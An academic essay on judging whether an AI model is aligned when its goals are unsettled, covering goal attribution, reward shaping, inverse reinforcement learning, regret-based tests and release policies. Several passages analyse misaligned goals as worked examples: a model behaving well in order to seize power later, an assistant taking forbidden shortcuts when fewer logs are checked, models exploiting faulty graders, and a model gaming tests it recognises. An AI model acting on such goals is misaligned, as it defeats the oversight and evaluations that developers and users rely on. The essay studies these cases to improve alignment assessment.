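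Williams's constraint would also exclude the swapped assistant, which learned from an enormous number of texts in which bankruptcy leaves people worse off. This assumes that the assistant has something like evidence. Williams starts from what Sally perceives, which he explains by the biological functions of her inner states. A language model would need a substitute for those biological functions, perhaps functions that its states acquired in training.

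Pautz objects that this leaves out conscious experience, which he thinks gives agents many of their reasons. He suggests an alternative on which an unconscious robot has no beliefs, even if it behaves like a person. If he is right and language models are not conscious, "it has no goal" may be the only admissible attribution for them. In that case, none of them would be aligned in the sense that requires having an acceptable goal.

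It is also unclear how much "reasonable" has to include. In an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Williams says that we can rationalise an agent's actions in the light of its evidence by interpreting it as believing that the universe is empty beyond the small region it can perceive and affect. We could similarly interpret an AI assistant as believing that its users exist only within the conversation, and as wanting the conversation to go well for them. To exclude such interpretations, we have to say that some beliefs are unreasonable even though nothing in the agent's evidence contradicts them.

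Williams suggests a test for whether a constraint like this is arbitrary. He imagines a community that reports lengths as bare numbers, so that a table's length is simply 1. Their neighbours also leave out the unit but measure in feet, so they give a different number. Both practices work, but each includes an arbitrary choice of unit. Similarly, a constraint on interpretation is arbitrary if we could replace it with another and still achieve what we interpret agents for. Williams thinks we interpret people partly to find those we can reason with, which requires them to respond to reasons.

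Developers interpret models partly for that purpose, but they also want to know what a model would do with more power, so they need to be able to recognise a bad goal. This makes Davidson's kind of charity dangerous. As Williams describes him, Davidson wanted interpreters to make an agent "a believer of the true, a lover of the good". An interpreter who followed this advice would prefer H to A whenever the other constraints didn't decide between them, because helping people is better than flattering them. The assistant would then count as aligned because of a rule of interpretation. On Williams's reading, Lewis asks only that the agent respond rationally to evidence and act rationally, and a model that behaves well in order to seize power later could do both.

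For judging alignment, it therefore seems best to require attributing reasonable beliefs and sensible means to the agent, without restricting its final aims. These requirements are not fully separate from judgments about aims, since wanting to eat mud is odd partly because nobody has a reason to want it. But we can't assume as much about what trained models are likely to want as we can about people, because what the models want is what we are trying to determine.

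### Simplicity, inner structure and history

Pautz also asks how Williams would deal with Kripke's problem about "plus" if the rival function differed from addition only for numbers too large for Sally to compute. Neither interpretation makes her more rational than the other. Similarly, one could say that the assistant aims to help everyone except people whose requests are longer than it could ever read.

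Requiring goals to be simple excludes those with pointless exceptions. But how simple a goal is depends on the language used to state it. A goal that takes three words in English may be complicated to state in terms of a network's activations, or the reverse. Lewis preferred interpretations that use natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. Williams says his early work led him to conclude that the proposed extra constraints, including Lewis's, didn't work. Simplicity also doesn't exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate planner-reward pairs. It is most useful for removing pointless exceptions after other constraints have removed the absurd interpretations.

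Another constraint is that an attributed goal must match the system's inner causal structure. This would count against H if researchers found that the assistant worked out what would help and then used the result only to make its flattery more convincing. Williams's version of the constraint is quite strong, requiring each of an agent's core beliefs and desires to correspond to a distinct inner state. His reason is that a robot running on a giant table of prepared responses seems to have no beliefs, however human its behaviour.

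Pautz replies by imagining an early human and a twin with the same experiences and dispositions. The twin's behaviour comes from a connectionist network that nobody could divide into matching states, so Williams's requirement implies that the twin believes nothing. Pautz says that if you switched between the two architectures every hour, you wouldn't notice, and it is implausible that your beliefs would keep vanishing. The example makes it harder to apply the requirement to language models, which are networks of this general kind. However, Pautz's argument relies on the twin being conscious, so it doesn't show that a network without experiences would have beliefs. A moderate version of the requirement seems safer. Researchers should exclude an attribution if they find a mechanism that conflicts with it, but they shouldn't conclude that a model has no goal just because they can't find a separate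 part for that goal.

Training history could also exclude goals, by analogy with biological function. If training strengthened an inner state because it tracked what users wanted, perhaps tracking what users want is that state's function. The swapped assistant's wish to do harm would fail this test, because harming users was never rewarded. But H, A and S all earned the same rewards in the same training, so history doesn't help to choose between them. On this view, two models with exactly the same parameters might also have different goals if their training runs differed, although nothing either model did would show it. By Williams's test, history looks arbitrary for someone who only wants to predict a model, but perhaps not for someone who wants to know how the model came to be that way.

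### Different numbers, same goal

The constraints so far exclude goals. We also need to know when two goals that look different are really one, or *G* will seem to contain conflicts that aren't there. Potential shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged, shows how different two versions of one goal can look. With the action *a* written in, the formula is

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

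Suppose a user asks for advice. The assistant can answer immediately, or ask a question first and then give a better answer. Let γ be 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much. Let Φ be 2 at the start, 20 after the assistant asks its question, and 0 at the end.

| | *R* | *R*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Asking a question | 0 | 0 + 18 − 2 = 16 |
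| Answering after the question | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Total for answering at once | 5 | 3 |
| Total for asking, then answering | 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9 | 16 + 0.9 · (−10) = 7 |

Asking first is still better by 4, because shaping has lowered both totals by 2, the value of Φ at the start. Someone who read *R*′ one line at a time would miss this and think the assistant loved asking questions and hated answering them.

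*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that shaping can add a positive reward at every step of a loop, although people sometimes say it adds none. Suppose the potential Φ is −10 everywhere except at the end of a conversation, where it is 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each further message then earns 0.9 · (−10) + 10 = 1, which looks like a goal of keeping users talking. But ending the conversation earns 10, and an endless conversation also earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the assistant gains nothing by continuing.

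The same paper restates a theorem that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Among changes to the rewards that depend only on single steps, only shaping and changes of unit or zero point are sure to preserve the best policies, whatever the environment and original rewards.

This guarantee depends on using the right γ. If the assistant is less patient, with a γ of 0.4, it should answer at once under *R*, for a total of 5 rather than 4, but ask first under the *R*′ in the table, for 12 rather than 3. Two reward functions that are interchangeable for one agent can therefore conflict for another, so a goal attribution has to include how patient the agent is as well as what it wants.

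### What a new environment brings out

Amin and Singh call an ambiguity "representational" if it makes no difference in any environment, and compare it to counting in dollars or cents. If the agent's patience can also vary and rewards depend only on its state, the only representational ambiguities are the scale of the rewards and a constant added to all of them. They call an ambiguity "experimental" if a different environment would reveal it. For example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* on the way. Moving the walls reveals that it values *y*, and in another maze it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

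Two reward functions can have the same best action but rank the alternatives differently. Suppose one gives an assistant 10 for pointing out a flaw in a customer's plan, 5 for asking for more information and 0 for praise, while another gives 10, 0 and 5. Pointing out the flaw scores highest under both. If a company that uses the assistant forbids it to criticise customers' plans, the best remaining action is asking for more information under the first function and praise under the second.

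Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which reward functions have the same optimal policies in a fixed environment. To construct such a function from an original one, choose any value ψ(*s*) for each state, and then any rewards *R*₂ for which the expected value of *R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γψ(*s*′) equals ψ(*s*) if action *a* was optimal under the original rewards and is lower if it wasn't. It can be lower by any amount, so the order of the suboptimal actions can change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider the stricter requirement that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two functions do so exactly when the first can be turned into the second by shaping, rescaling and a change they call S′-redistribution.

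S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. It is easy to overlook and could be dangerous. Suppose the assistant can do a job carefully, for a reward of 5, or take a forbidden shortcut. In training, somebody checks the log half the time.

| | Shortcut, if somebody checks | Shortcut, if nobody checks | Average when half are checked | Average when a tenth are checked |
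|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes shortcuts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dislikes getting caught | 0 | 8 | 4 | 7.2 |

During training, both assistants work carefully and rank every policy in the same order. When a busy customer checks only a tenth of the logs, the second assistant starts taking shortcuts. Skalse and colleagues prove that the average reward for a shortcut could have taken any value at this new rate of checking. For example, rewards of −116 with a check and 124 without one also average 4 in training, where half the logs are checked, but they average 100 for the busy customer. The result holds whenever the new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, provided that rewards can depend on those outcomes.

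An approximate fit to behaviour in several environments can be weak evidence for a goal attribution. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs two environments in which an agent's actions have almost no effect on what happens next. Nearly optimal behaviour in both is compatible with a reward function that leads to poor results in a third environment, where actions matter a great deal. An attribution may therefore have very little support even if it makes few mistakes in environments where the agent's actions hardly matter.

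If *G* were the set of goals that fit the tests run so far, then until somebody varied the rate of checking, it would include the goal of not getting caught, even for an assistant that would never take the shortcut. So *G* should depend on everything the model would do, including in environments nobody has built. A developer that has run few tests should say it doesn't yet know what *G* contains.

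### Is the edge of the set settled?

Several of these constraints are vague. Ordinary use of "goal" doesn't tell us exactly how many mistakes an attribution may make, or how unreasonable a belief it may assign. Suppose the candidate goals mix helping with winning approval, and the designers will accept a weight of up to 20% on approval. The weights that count as admissible might depend on how many mistakes we allow in 1,000 choices:

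| Mistakes allowed | Admissible weights on approval | "It is aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Up to 10% | Supertrue |
| 50 | Up to 18% | Supertrue |
| 60 | Up to 25% | Gap |

If ordinary usage permits all three limits, "the assistant is determinately aligned" is true on two of them and false on the third. So it can be unsettled whether the assistant's alignment is unsettled, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

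*Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness* sets out the usual reply, which Rosanna Keefe has developed most fully. "Admissible" is also vague, so we apply the method again, this time to the ways of making "admissible" exact. This means giving up the principle that whatever is determinately so is determinately determinately so. Suppose someone allows 50 mistakes but regards 40 and 60 as reasonable limits too. With a limit of 50, the assistant is determinately aligned, but it is not determinately determinately aligned, because with a limit of 60 it is not determinately aligned.

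Timothy Williamson argued that a sharp boundary comes back anyway. If a claim stays true however many times we put "determinately" in front of it, then it also does so by any other standard that counts as reasonable by ours, because removing one "determinately" from an endless series leaves an endless series. So any claim with this status determinately has it, and Williamson concluded that the status has no borderline cases. Keefe avoids this conclusion by saying that we can describe the vagueness of "determinately" only in a richer language, whose own "determinately" is vague in turn, and so on without end.

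This reply has three problems. Keefe wants to tell us that every language in the series is vague, but that cannot be stated in any of them. (The paper argues for this partly on the ground that infinity plus one is no larger than infinity. That confuses the size of a series with the order of its members, but it is still difficult to talk about every level at once.) The categories also multiply, from 3 at the first level to 5 at the second and 9 at the third. With only five candidate goals to sort, some of the nine would be empty, and there would be a sharp line where, according to the theory, there is none. Finally, ordinary speakers hear "determinately determinately" as emphasis, if they make any sense of it at all.

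The paper proposes letting the admissible set change over time. We judge cases first, the judgements imply a set, and we revise the set when a later judgement conflicts with it. This may describe how people use "tall", but it would be a bad way to assess a model, because a company could always get the answer it wanted by judging its model aligned and adjusting the set to fit.

For assurances, a simpler solution is to use the most generous limit that anyone could reasonably defend. If a model is aligned on every attribution that the limit of 60 admits, it is also aligned on every attribution that the limits of 40 and 50 admit, because the lower limits admit no additional attributions. The developer can then give the assurance without settling which limit is right. However, some models that would pass under a stricter limit, like the assistant in the table, get no assurance. "Reasonably defend"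 is also vague, but unless the limit is loose enough to admit absurd goals, setting it too generously only means withholding an assurance that might have been justified.

### Who should choose?

Observation alone can't supply all of these constraints, as Armstrong and Mindermann stress (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020), so somebody has to choose the rest.

Whoever chooses the constraints can check a proposed set of admissible goals against cases where nearly everyone agrees. The set should imply that a chess engine reprogrammed to lose its pieces is trying to lose them, and that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing the coin. If the set leaves it unsettled whether an ordinary kind nurse wants her patients to recover, it is too wide. If it can't classify any model as misaligned, even one that researchers deliberately trained to deceive them, it is too narrow. Whoever chooses the constraints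 should also publish them before anyone assesses the model, along with the number of mistakes they allow, and apply them unchanged to competing models. If a later discovery about the model removes a goal from the set, the assessors should be able to name the constraint that the goal violates.

Designers should say which goals they would accept, within legal limits, but they should not choose *G* alone, because every goal they leave out makes an assurance easier to give. If Williams is right that a constraint is legitimate only when it serves the purpose of interpreting, the people who will rely on the result should also be involved in the choice. A customer who wants help with spreadsheets may be content with a set based on present behaviour. A regulator deciding whether a model may run unsupervised needs a set that distinguishes between goals that would lead to different behaviour only when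 nobody is checking. Philosophers and interpretability researchers can explain what each constraint assumes, but they cannot say which purpose the assurance has to serve.

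## Can a model be tested against every admissible goal?

Once the admissible set *G* is fixed, an assessor still has to find out whether the designers could tolerate every goal in it. For each goal, the assessor needs to know what a model with that goal would do in its intended job, and how bad the designers would find the result. A short description such as "win the user's approval" doesn't show how much harm a goal would do.

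### Regret, goal by goal

The general theory of supervaluation supplies no such test, but one can build it in four steps:

1. Fix *G*, using constraints published in advance.
2. For each goal in *G*, work out what the model would do in the planned deployment if it pursued that goal competently.
3. Score that conduct by the designers' standard and subtract the score from the best achievable one. The difference is the goal's regret.
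4. Compare each regret with the tolerance ε that the designers stated beforehand.

"It is aligned" is supertrue if the largest regret across admissible goals is at most ε, and superfalse if the smallest is above ε. Otherwise, the claim is neither supertrue nor superfalse.

Suppose a company plans to give the invented assistant 100 programming jobs, and the designers award a point for each job done properly. In four of the jobs, the user hopes to hear that a flawed program is fine. An assistant that competently pursued A would say so and lose four points. In three others, the automatic test contains a mistake, so only a wrong program passes. An assistant that competently pursued S would submit the wrong program each time, and the designers score each wrong program 10 points below a right one. The regret is therefore 0 for H, 4 for A and 30 for S.

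Until now the designers have accepted only H. With a tolerance of 5, they also accept A for this work, though they might reject it for advice on business plans, where flattery does more harm.

| Admissible goals | Tolerance 3 | Tolerance 5 | Tolerance 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and A | Gap | Aligned | Aligned |
| H, A and S | Gap | Gap | Aligned |
| A and S | Misaligned | Gap | Aligned |
| S | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned |

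The word "competently" in step 2 matters because the present assistant will do the same thing in the 100 jobs whichever admissible goal we attribute to it. The company can measure the regret of that conduct without mentioning goals. The four steps apply to a more reliable successor, which would no longer do the things that count as mistakes under the goal we attribute to it.

Someone might prefer to average the regrets. With weights of 0.90 for H, 0.08 for A and 0.02 for S, the average is

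0.90 · 0 + 0.08 · 4 + 0.02 · 30 = 0.92

The average regret of 0.92 is well within the tolerance of 5, although the regret for S alone is six times the tolerance. The average would exceed 5 only if the regret for S passed 234. If the goal is unknown and the weights are sound probabilities, 0.92 is the expected loss, which is useful to a company that buys many such assistants and can accept a few bad ones. If the goal is unsettled, the weight of 0.02 on S isn't the chance that S is the real goal, because no fact makes S the right answer. Supervaluation ignores the weights and checks whether any admissible goal breaks the tolerance. It is the better method for someone who needs an assurance that holds on every reading, but it is too strict for someone who would accept a small risk.

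### Rewards that fit what an agent does

To apply the test, an assessor needs a list of candidate goals. Inverse reinforcement learning methods produce candidates by observing an agent's behaviour and inferring a reward function that would explain it. Because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, earlier methods added a rule for choosing one. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes some newer methods that estimate the whole set, known as the feasible rewards, and leave the choice until later.

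Suppose the assistant can answer a user in three ways, with invented scores for help and approval:

| Answer | Help | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 0 |
| Tactful | 8 | 6 |
| Flattering | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the assistant maximises (1 − *w*) · help + *w* · approval for some weight *w*, and it gives the tactful answer. A blunt answer would have scored higher if *w* were below 1/4, and flattery would have scored higher if *w* were above 2/3, so the feasible weights run from 1/4 to 2/3. If the developers care only about help, any weight strictly between these limits has a regret of 2 here, and they can accept the assistant without knowing which weight is right. But if a user insists on a yes or no, the assistant can't be tactful. Weights below 1/2 then lead to a blunt answer and a regret of 0, while weights above 1/2 lead to flattery and a regret of 10. The developers should therefore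 test a case of this kind.

Goals in the feasible set only have to fit the evidence so far, so the set can be larger than *G*. It contains every goal in *G*, provided the assessor doesn't discard a goal for an unlucky run of mistakes that the constraints would allow overall. So if every feasible goal passes, every goal in *G* passes too, and the developer has shown that "it is aligned" is supertrue without knowing exactly what *G* contains. If some feasible goal fails, the developer has to find out whether that goal is in *G*.

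Researchers in this field usually treat the set as a measure of what they don't know about the expert's true reward. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes its members as equally plausible candidates for that reward, and extends the definition to experts who fall short of the best possible result by an amount within a known range. But the calculation would give the same set of weights even if none of them were correct.

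Observing more agents can narrow the set of admissible goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding agents who act less than optimally can shrink the set considerably, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers the case in which no agent acts optimally. A developer could use earlier versions of a model as the less capable agents, but this makes sense only if they had the same goal as the final version. If training changed the goal, the set would be narrower only because of a false assumption.

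### A driving test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, tried to design something like a driving test, a short set of questions that would establish whether a robot shares a person's values. They had to say exactly what passing should establish. If *R* is the human's reward function, they call a robot's policy π′ ε-aligned in an environment when

*V*\*(*s*) − *V*^π′(*s*) ≤ ε for every state *s*

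*V*\*(*s*) is the highest expected reward, by the human's standard, that any policy could get from state *s* onwards, and *V*^π′(*s*) is the expected reward from the robot's policy by the same standard. The difference between them is called regret. The limit on regret applies in every state, so a robot can't make up for a disaster in one situation by doing well in others, as it could if the designers only added up points over 100 jobs.

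If the robot acts optimally by its own reward function *R*′, it is exactly aligned when every policy that is best under *R*′ is also best under *R*. It isn't enough that the human's preferred policy is among the best under *R*′. A robot whose reward is zero everywhere meets that weaker condition, but it might do anything. Similarly, an assistant that puts a weight of exactly 2/3 on approval is indifferent between tact and flattery. Its weight is feasible after one tactful answer, yet next time it might flatter. Brown and colleagues therefore remove such borderline rewards from the feasible set. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features known to both human and robot, such as the colours of the squares it crosses. Wherever action *a* is best for the human and *b* isn't, they require

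**w**′ · (Φ_*a* − Φ_*b*) > 0

Here **w**′ lists the robot's weights. Φ_*a* lists the total of each feature, with later amounts discounted, if the robot starts with action *a* and then acts as the human would like. A robot that meets all these conditions is aligned.

Many of the conditions are redundant, so the test can be short. In one simulated world, a robot has to cross white squares (−1 each) to reach a green square (+50) while avoiding blue water (−50). Two questions are enough to verify any robot that satisfies the assumptions. One tests whether it would rather reach the green square than wander over more white ones, and the other tests whether it prefers white squares to water. In a driving simulation with a computer standing in for the human, the researchers collected 100 preferences and reduced them to six questions that separated aligned from misaligned rewards without error. A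 pilot study with real human preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

A tester can verify alignment without learning which reward the robot has. In another result, the tester may build special environments and see the robot's entire policy in each. Two such environments are enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments that share the same states and human reward, while identifying the robot's reward takes a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. So it can be easier to show that all the remaining candidate rewards are acceptable than to identify the right one, which is encouraging because the robot may not have a single right one.

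Language models satisfy the assumptions much less well. Nobody has a list of features that a model and its designers share, and a model that recognises the test can give the answers its designers want. The researchers note that even with robots, exact verification is impossible if the tester can only watch individual actions, because the robot might act differently the next time it reaches the same state.

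### Inferring the reward of a language model

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the grader. For each prompt they then compared a continuation by the trained model with one by the original. They looked for a reward *R* that scores the trained model's text higher, assuming that

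*P*(trained text preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (*R*(trained) − *R*(original))))

where α is a fixed number. The reward was a weighted sum of features taken from a language model's internal representation of the text. Instead of choosing one set of weights, they kept a probability distribution over all of them and updated it in five rounds, each with new pairs.

The distribution narrowed as the rounds went on. The researchers measure its width by the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the variances of all the weights. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, it was −196 after fitting in a single round and −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs stayed at about 75%. This fall of 701 adds up small changes in many weights. With 2,000 weights, for example, it would mean that a typical standard deviation had shrunk by about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating gives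 the same final distribution whether the evidence arrives in one batch or five. If both versions used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the researchers' method of approximation, not from the evidence.

In their most useful experiment for a supertruth test, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model, this time on the average of the inferred rewards. With the average from the first round of inference, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Averages from later rounds produced coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier had. So a reward can seem to explain past choices reasonably well and still lead to bad conduct when a model pursues it competently. But they tried only the average reward from each round. To test every candidate, or at least a good sample, they would have to draw many rewards from the distribution,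 train a model on each and look at the worst result.

The researchers assume throughout that the trained model has one hidden reward, and they check their estimate against the toxicity classifier. That classifier was the trained objective, which can differ from the goal a system ends up with, as it did for the CoinRun agent. Narrowing the estimate can therefore remove the researchers' ignorance at most. Suppose an assistant follows H in half of the contested situations and A in the other half. With enough data, this method could settle on an equal mixture of helping and pleasing, with a very narrow distribution around it. This would show that the researchers had estimated the proportions well, but not that the assistant had the mixture as its goal.

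In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), many of them the same researchers, give more attention to failures, which they define as pairs of texts that an inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They require the preferred text to outscore the other by some margin *M* in an ordinary pair, and by a larger margin in a failure. They prove that the larger margin makes the set of feasible rewards strictly smaller, and conclude that it reduces ambiguity.

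In the margin-based version of the method, the larger margin in the theorem rules out some reward functions but no goals. Suppose *M* is 0.8, the value in the paper's experiments, and the larger margin is 1.6. A reward that puts the preferred text ahead by 1 point in a failure no longer qualifies. Doubling all its weights doubles every lead, so this one becomes 2 points and the new reward meets every requirement. The new reward is still the same goal in different units. Any goal that was feasible before is still feasible after rescaling, so the proof removes neither ignorance about the model's goal nor unsettledness in the goal itself.

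The method may still help in practice because it focuses the reward model on difficult examples. Retraining a small model with the failure-aware reward reduced its toxicity rate to about 6%, compared with 9% for a reward inferred in the standard way and 4% for the true reward. Across 10,000 online comments, the failure-aware reward was right about 1,001 that the standard reward got wrong, and wrong about 457 that the standard reward got right.

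The inferred rewards that classified best were not always closest to the true reward, though. The researchers also measured the distance between each inferred reward and the true one, after adjusting for units. They write that the version that finds failures without outside labels had the smallest distance, but in their table its two variants had distances of 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.69 and 0.71 for the standard methods. Those two variants still had the best F1 scores, a common measure of classification. An assessor who kept only the best-predicting candidate could therefore discard one closer to the true reward.

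*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a program that describes a reward in words. It uses versions of a model saved at successive points in training and the reward signal that trained it. A language model examines how the answers changed between versions and proposes objectives, such as "increase response length". The program keeps the objective that best explains the part of the reward still unaccounted for, checks that other language models can score answers by it consistently, and repeats. The user decides how many objectives to look for.

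To see how much of the reward such a list captures, the researchers trained a new model on the list and scored its answers by the original reward. The new model consistently scored more than 90% as high as one trained directly on the original reward. In one case, the original reward was an openly available model meant to encourage helpfulness. A typical list gave a weight of 0.35 to specific, clear practical advice, 0.27 to longer answers and 0.08 to permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. The program listed a misaligned objective in 20 of 34 runs (58.8%), while simply asking a language model for a list never found one.

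A developer who ran Obj-Disco once could easily have missed the permissiveness. The 90% figure wouldn't reveal the omission, because it is an average and an objective with a small weight may barely affect it. The developer would then be ignorant of a fact about the reward, one they could check by scoring matched pairs of permissive and cautious replies. But there may be no fact about whether the reward contains two objectives, for detail and length, or one for thoroughness. The user decides that by choosing how many objectives to look for. Chen and colleagues assume one reward signal, which they can query directly, so their lists describe what training rewarded and don't establish what the model's own goal is.

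### How many goals have to pass?

The requirement that every admissible goal pass is strict, and one could relax it by asking what share of them pass. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, work out the logic of such shares. They give each admissible way of making a sentence precise a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and define

value of a sentence = total weight of the precise versions on which it is true

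A value of 1 corresponds to supertruth and a value of 0 to superfalsity. With the earlier weights and a tolerance of 5, "it is aligned" has a value of 0.98, because it is true on H and A.

Iacona and Iaquinto say the number can be understood as a degree of truth, which they call verity, or as the degree to which it is rational to accept the sentence, which they call credibility. The credibility reading is compatible with holding that the sentence is simply true or false, or even that no vague sentence is either. A verity of 0.98 would mean that "the assistant is aligned" is very nearly true, whereas the sentence could have a credibility of 0.98 and be completely false.

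The values follow the rules of probability, so the conclusion of a valid argument can have a lower value than any of its premises. If the shortfall of a sentence is 1 minus its value, the conclusion's shortfall is at most the sum of the premises' shortfalls. In a valid safety argument with ten premises, each with a value of 0.98, the conclusion is therefore guaranteed a value of only 0.80. With fifty such premises, the guaranteed minimum is 0. If every premise is supertrue, the conclusion is too, however many premises there are.

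Iacona and Iaquinto take the weights as given, but an assessor would need a way to set them. Counting all the admissible goals equally gives "it is aligned" a value of 2/3. If someone then divides S into scoring well with this grader and scoring well with any grader, and neither counts as aligned, the value drops to 1/2 although the assistant hasn't changed. Equal weights are also impossible if there are infinitely many admissible goals. An assessor could give more weight to goals that better predict the assistant's choices, but would then have to decide how much weight a goal loses for each mistake. Estimates of how likely training was to produce each goal are reasonable weights when the goal is unknown, but they give the claim a credibility and don't show that an unsettled claim is 98% true.

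A share also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. It stays at 0.98 if the regret of S rises from 30 to 3,000. An assessor who reports a share should also report the largest regret.

### Is the test usable?

In a small simulated world, an assessor can compute the regret of every candidate goal. For a language model, step 2 is the difficult step. An assessor could train a copy of the model to pursue each candidate goal and run the copies in an imitation of the deployment, much as Bou and colleagues did with their averages. This is expensive and works only if training gives each copy the intended goal. The experiments with planted objectives showed that this is hard to confirm.

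An assessor can sometimes cover a long list of goals by testing only the worst one. Suppose *G* contains every mixture of help and approval with a weight of up to 0.6 on approval, and the designers score only help. Moving weight from help to approval can never make the best policy more helpful, so the assessor needs to test only the mixture with a weight of 0.6 on approval. When the assistant must choose between bluntness and flattery, the best policy under that mixture is to flatter, which has a regret of 10. The assistant therefore can't pass if the tolerance is 5.

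Whether a model can pass depends on its deployment as well as its goals. If the company repairs the three faulty tests, S no longer leads to wrong programs and its regret falls to 0. The assistant then passes with all three goals admissible. By the same reasoning, a model with the goal of harming people would pass if its deployment gave it no means of doing so. Brown and colleagues define alignment relative to an environment, and a developer should do the same by reporting that the assistant is aligned for these 100 jobs. Passing is much harder for a model deployed with wide powers, because one goal in *G* that leads to bad behavior may have an enormous regret.

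A model can also fail the test. With a tolerance of 5, an assistant whose only admissible goal is S is determinately misaligned. Assessors can check that their version of the test can fail a model by trying it on models that researchers deliberately trained to exploit their graders. But an assessor who works from a set of goals that merely fit the evidence will seldom find a model determinately misaligned, because the evidence would have to rule out every acceptable goal. H remains in the set for any model that has behaved well so far, including one that would behave badly later.

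The result is most useful to a developer if the assessor reports each goal's regret and the situations that produce it. In the example, the report would name S and the three faulty tests. If S is on the list only because nobody has tried the assistant on a faulty test, the developer should try one. If S would stay on the list even if we knew everything about the assistant, no further experiment will remove it. The developer can still either repair the tests, retrain the assistant and assess the new version, or limit the claim of alignment to work in which S does no harm.

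## How should one decide about release when it is unsettled whether a model is aligned?

Whatever an assessment finds, the company still has to release the assistant or hold it back, and it may have to choose while H and A are both admissible.

### What do the stakes depend on?

Often the company can ignore the question of the goal altogether. Suppose release is worth 10 unless the assistant seriously harms a customer, in which case the company loses 1,000, and that the probability of such harm is 0.002. Release is then worth, on average,

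0.998 · 10 − 0.002 · 1000 = 7.98

and holding back is worth 0. H and A fit the same dispositions, so the probability of harm is 0.002 on both, and deciding between them would not change the sum. OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra were likewise about what the model did.

The sum is no longer enough if something depends on the word "aligned" itself. Williams (2017) points out in *Indeterminate Oughts* that promises and contracts can turn almost any vagueness into a moral problem. One of his examples is a contract to install a water main "safely". Suppose the company has promised a hospital an aligned assistant. If it is unsettled whether the assistant is aligned, it is also unsettled whether delivering it keeps the promise, even if everyone knows exactly how the assistant will behave on the wards.

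Some of these cases reduce to questions about conduct. If the company only fears a lawsuit, it needs to know how likely a judge is to find a breach, which it can estimate from earlier rulings. The remaining question is whether the company has kept its word, regardless of what anyone will do about it.

Even when it is unsettled whether a model is aligned, this may make no difference to the decision. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, imagines a word, "hails", for which it is unsettled whether it means heads or tails. You should still be 50% confident that a fair coin will land hails, because you should be 50% confident on either meaning. Similarly, a company's contract might leave open which of two audits an "aligned" assistant has to pass. If the assistant has a 99.7% chance of passing each, the company can be 99.7% confident of keeping its promise, even though the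 contract doesn't settle which audit is required.

### "Only if aligned" and "unless misaligned"

Suppose two directors each draft a release policy. One writes "release the model only if it is true that it is aligned", and the other writes "release the model unless it is true that it is misaligned".

| "It is aligned" | Only if aligned | Unless misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Supertrue | Release | Release |
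| Superfalse | Hold back | Hold back |
| Neither | Hold back | Release |

One policy is to release a model only if it is true that the model is aligned. Another is to release it unless that claim is false. If every claim is either true or false, the two policies are the same. But if truth is supertruth, as Fine holds, a claim is true only when it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise, so the claim that the model is aligned could be neither true nor false. In that case, the first policy rules out release and the second allows it.

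The difference depends on the word "true", as Williams shows with a bower bird that values an outcome by the number of blue things in it. The bird can make either one blue object or two objects on the border between blue and green. If it counts things that are blue, the two borderline objects add either 2 or 0, and it is unsettled which. If it counts things of which it is *true* that they are blue, the borderline objects add 0 for anyone who believes in truth-value gaps, so the bird should make the blue one. Similarly, if the directors delete "it is true that" from their policies, neither policy clearly determines what to do in the gap. Keeping the phrase won't help on Barnes and Williams's theory, where either "it is aligned" or "it is misaligned" is true but it is unsettled which.

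The directors can avoid this dispute by adopting the policy "release the model only if it is aligned on every admissible attribution", which has the same result whichever theory of truth is right. They also have to decide whether to be this strict. Williams mentions a principle of moral safety, according to which it is wrong to risk anything it would be wrong to bring about. Someone who extended the principle from risk to unsettledness would hold the model back. But if a company also requires determinate misalignment before withdrawing a model, it will neither release a model whose alignment is unsettled nor withdraw one that is already in use, for example in a hospital.

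### What a test is worth

Suppose the company values delivering the assistant at 10 if doing so keeps its promise and at −1000 if doing so breaks it, regardless of what the assistant later does. Holding the assistant back is worth 0.

Take first the case in which the assistant's goal is merely unknown, and let *p* be the company's credence, or degree of confidence, that the assistant is aligned. Delivery is worth

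10*p* − 1000(1 − *p*) = 1010*p* − 1000

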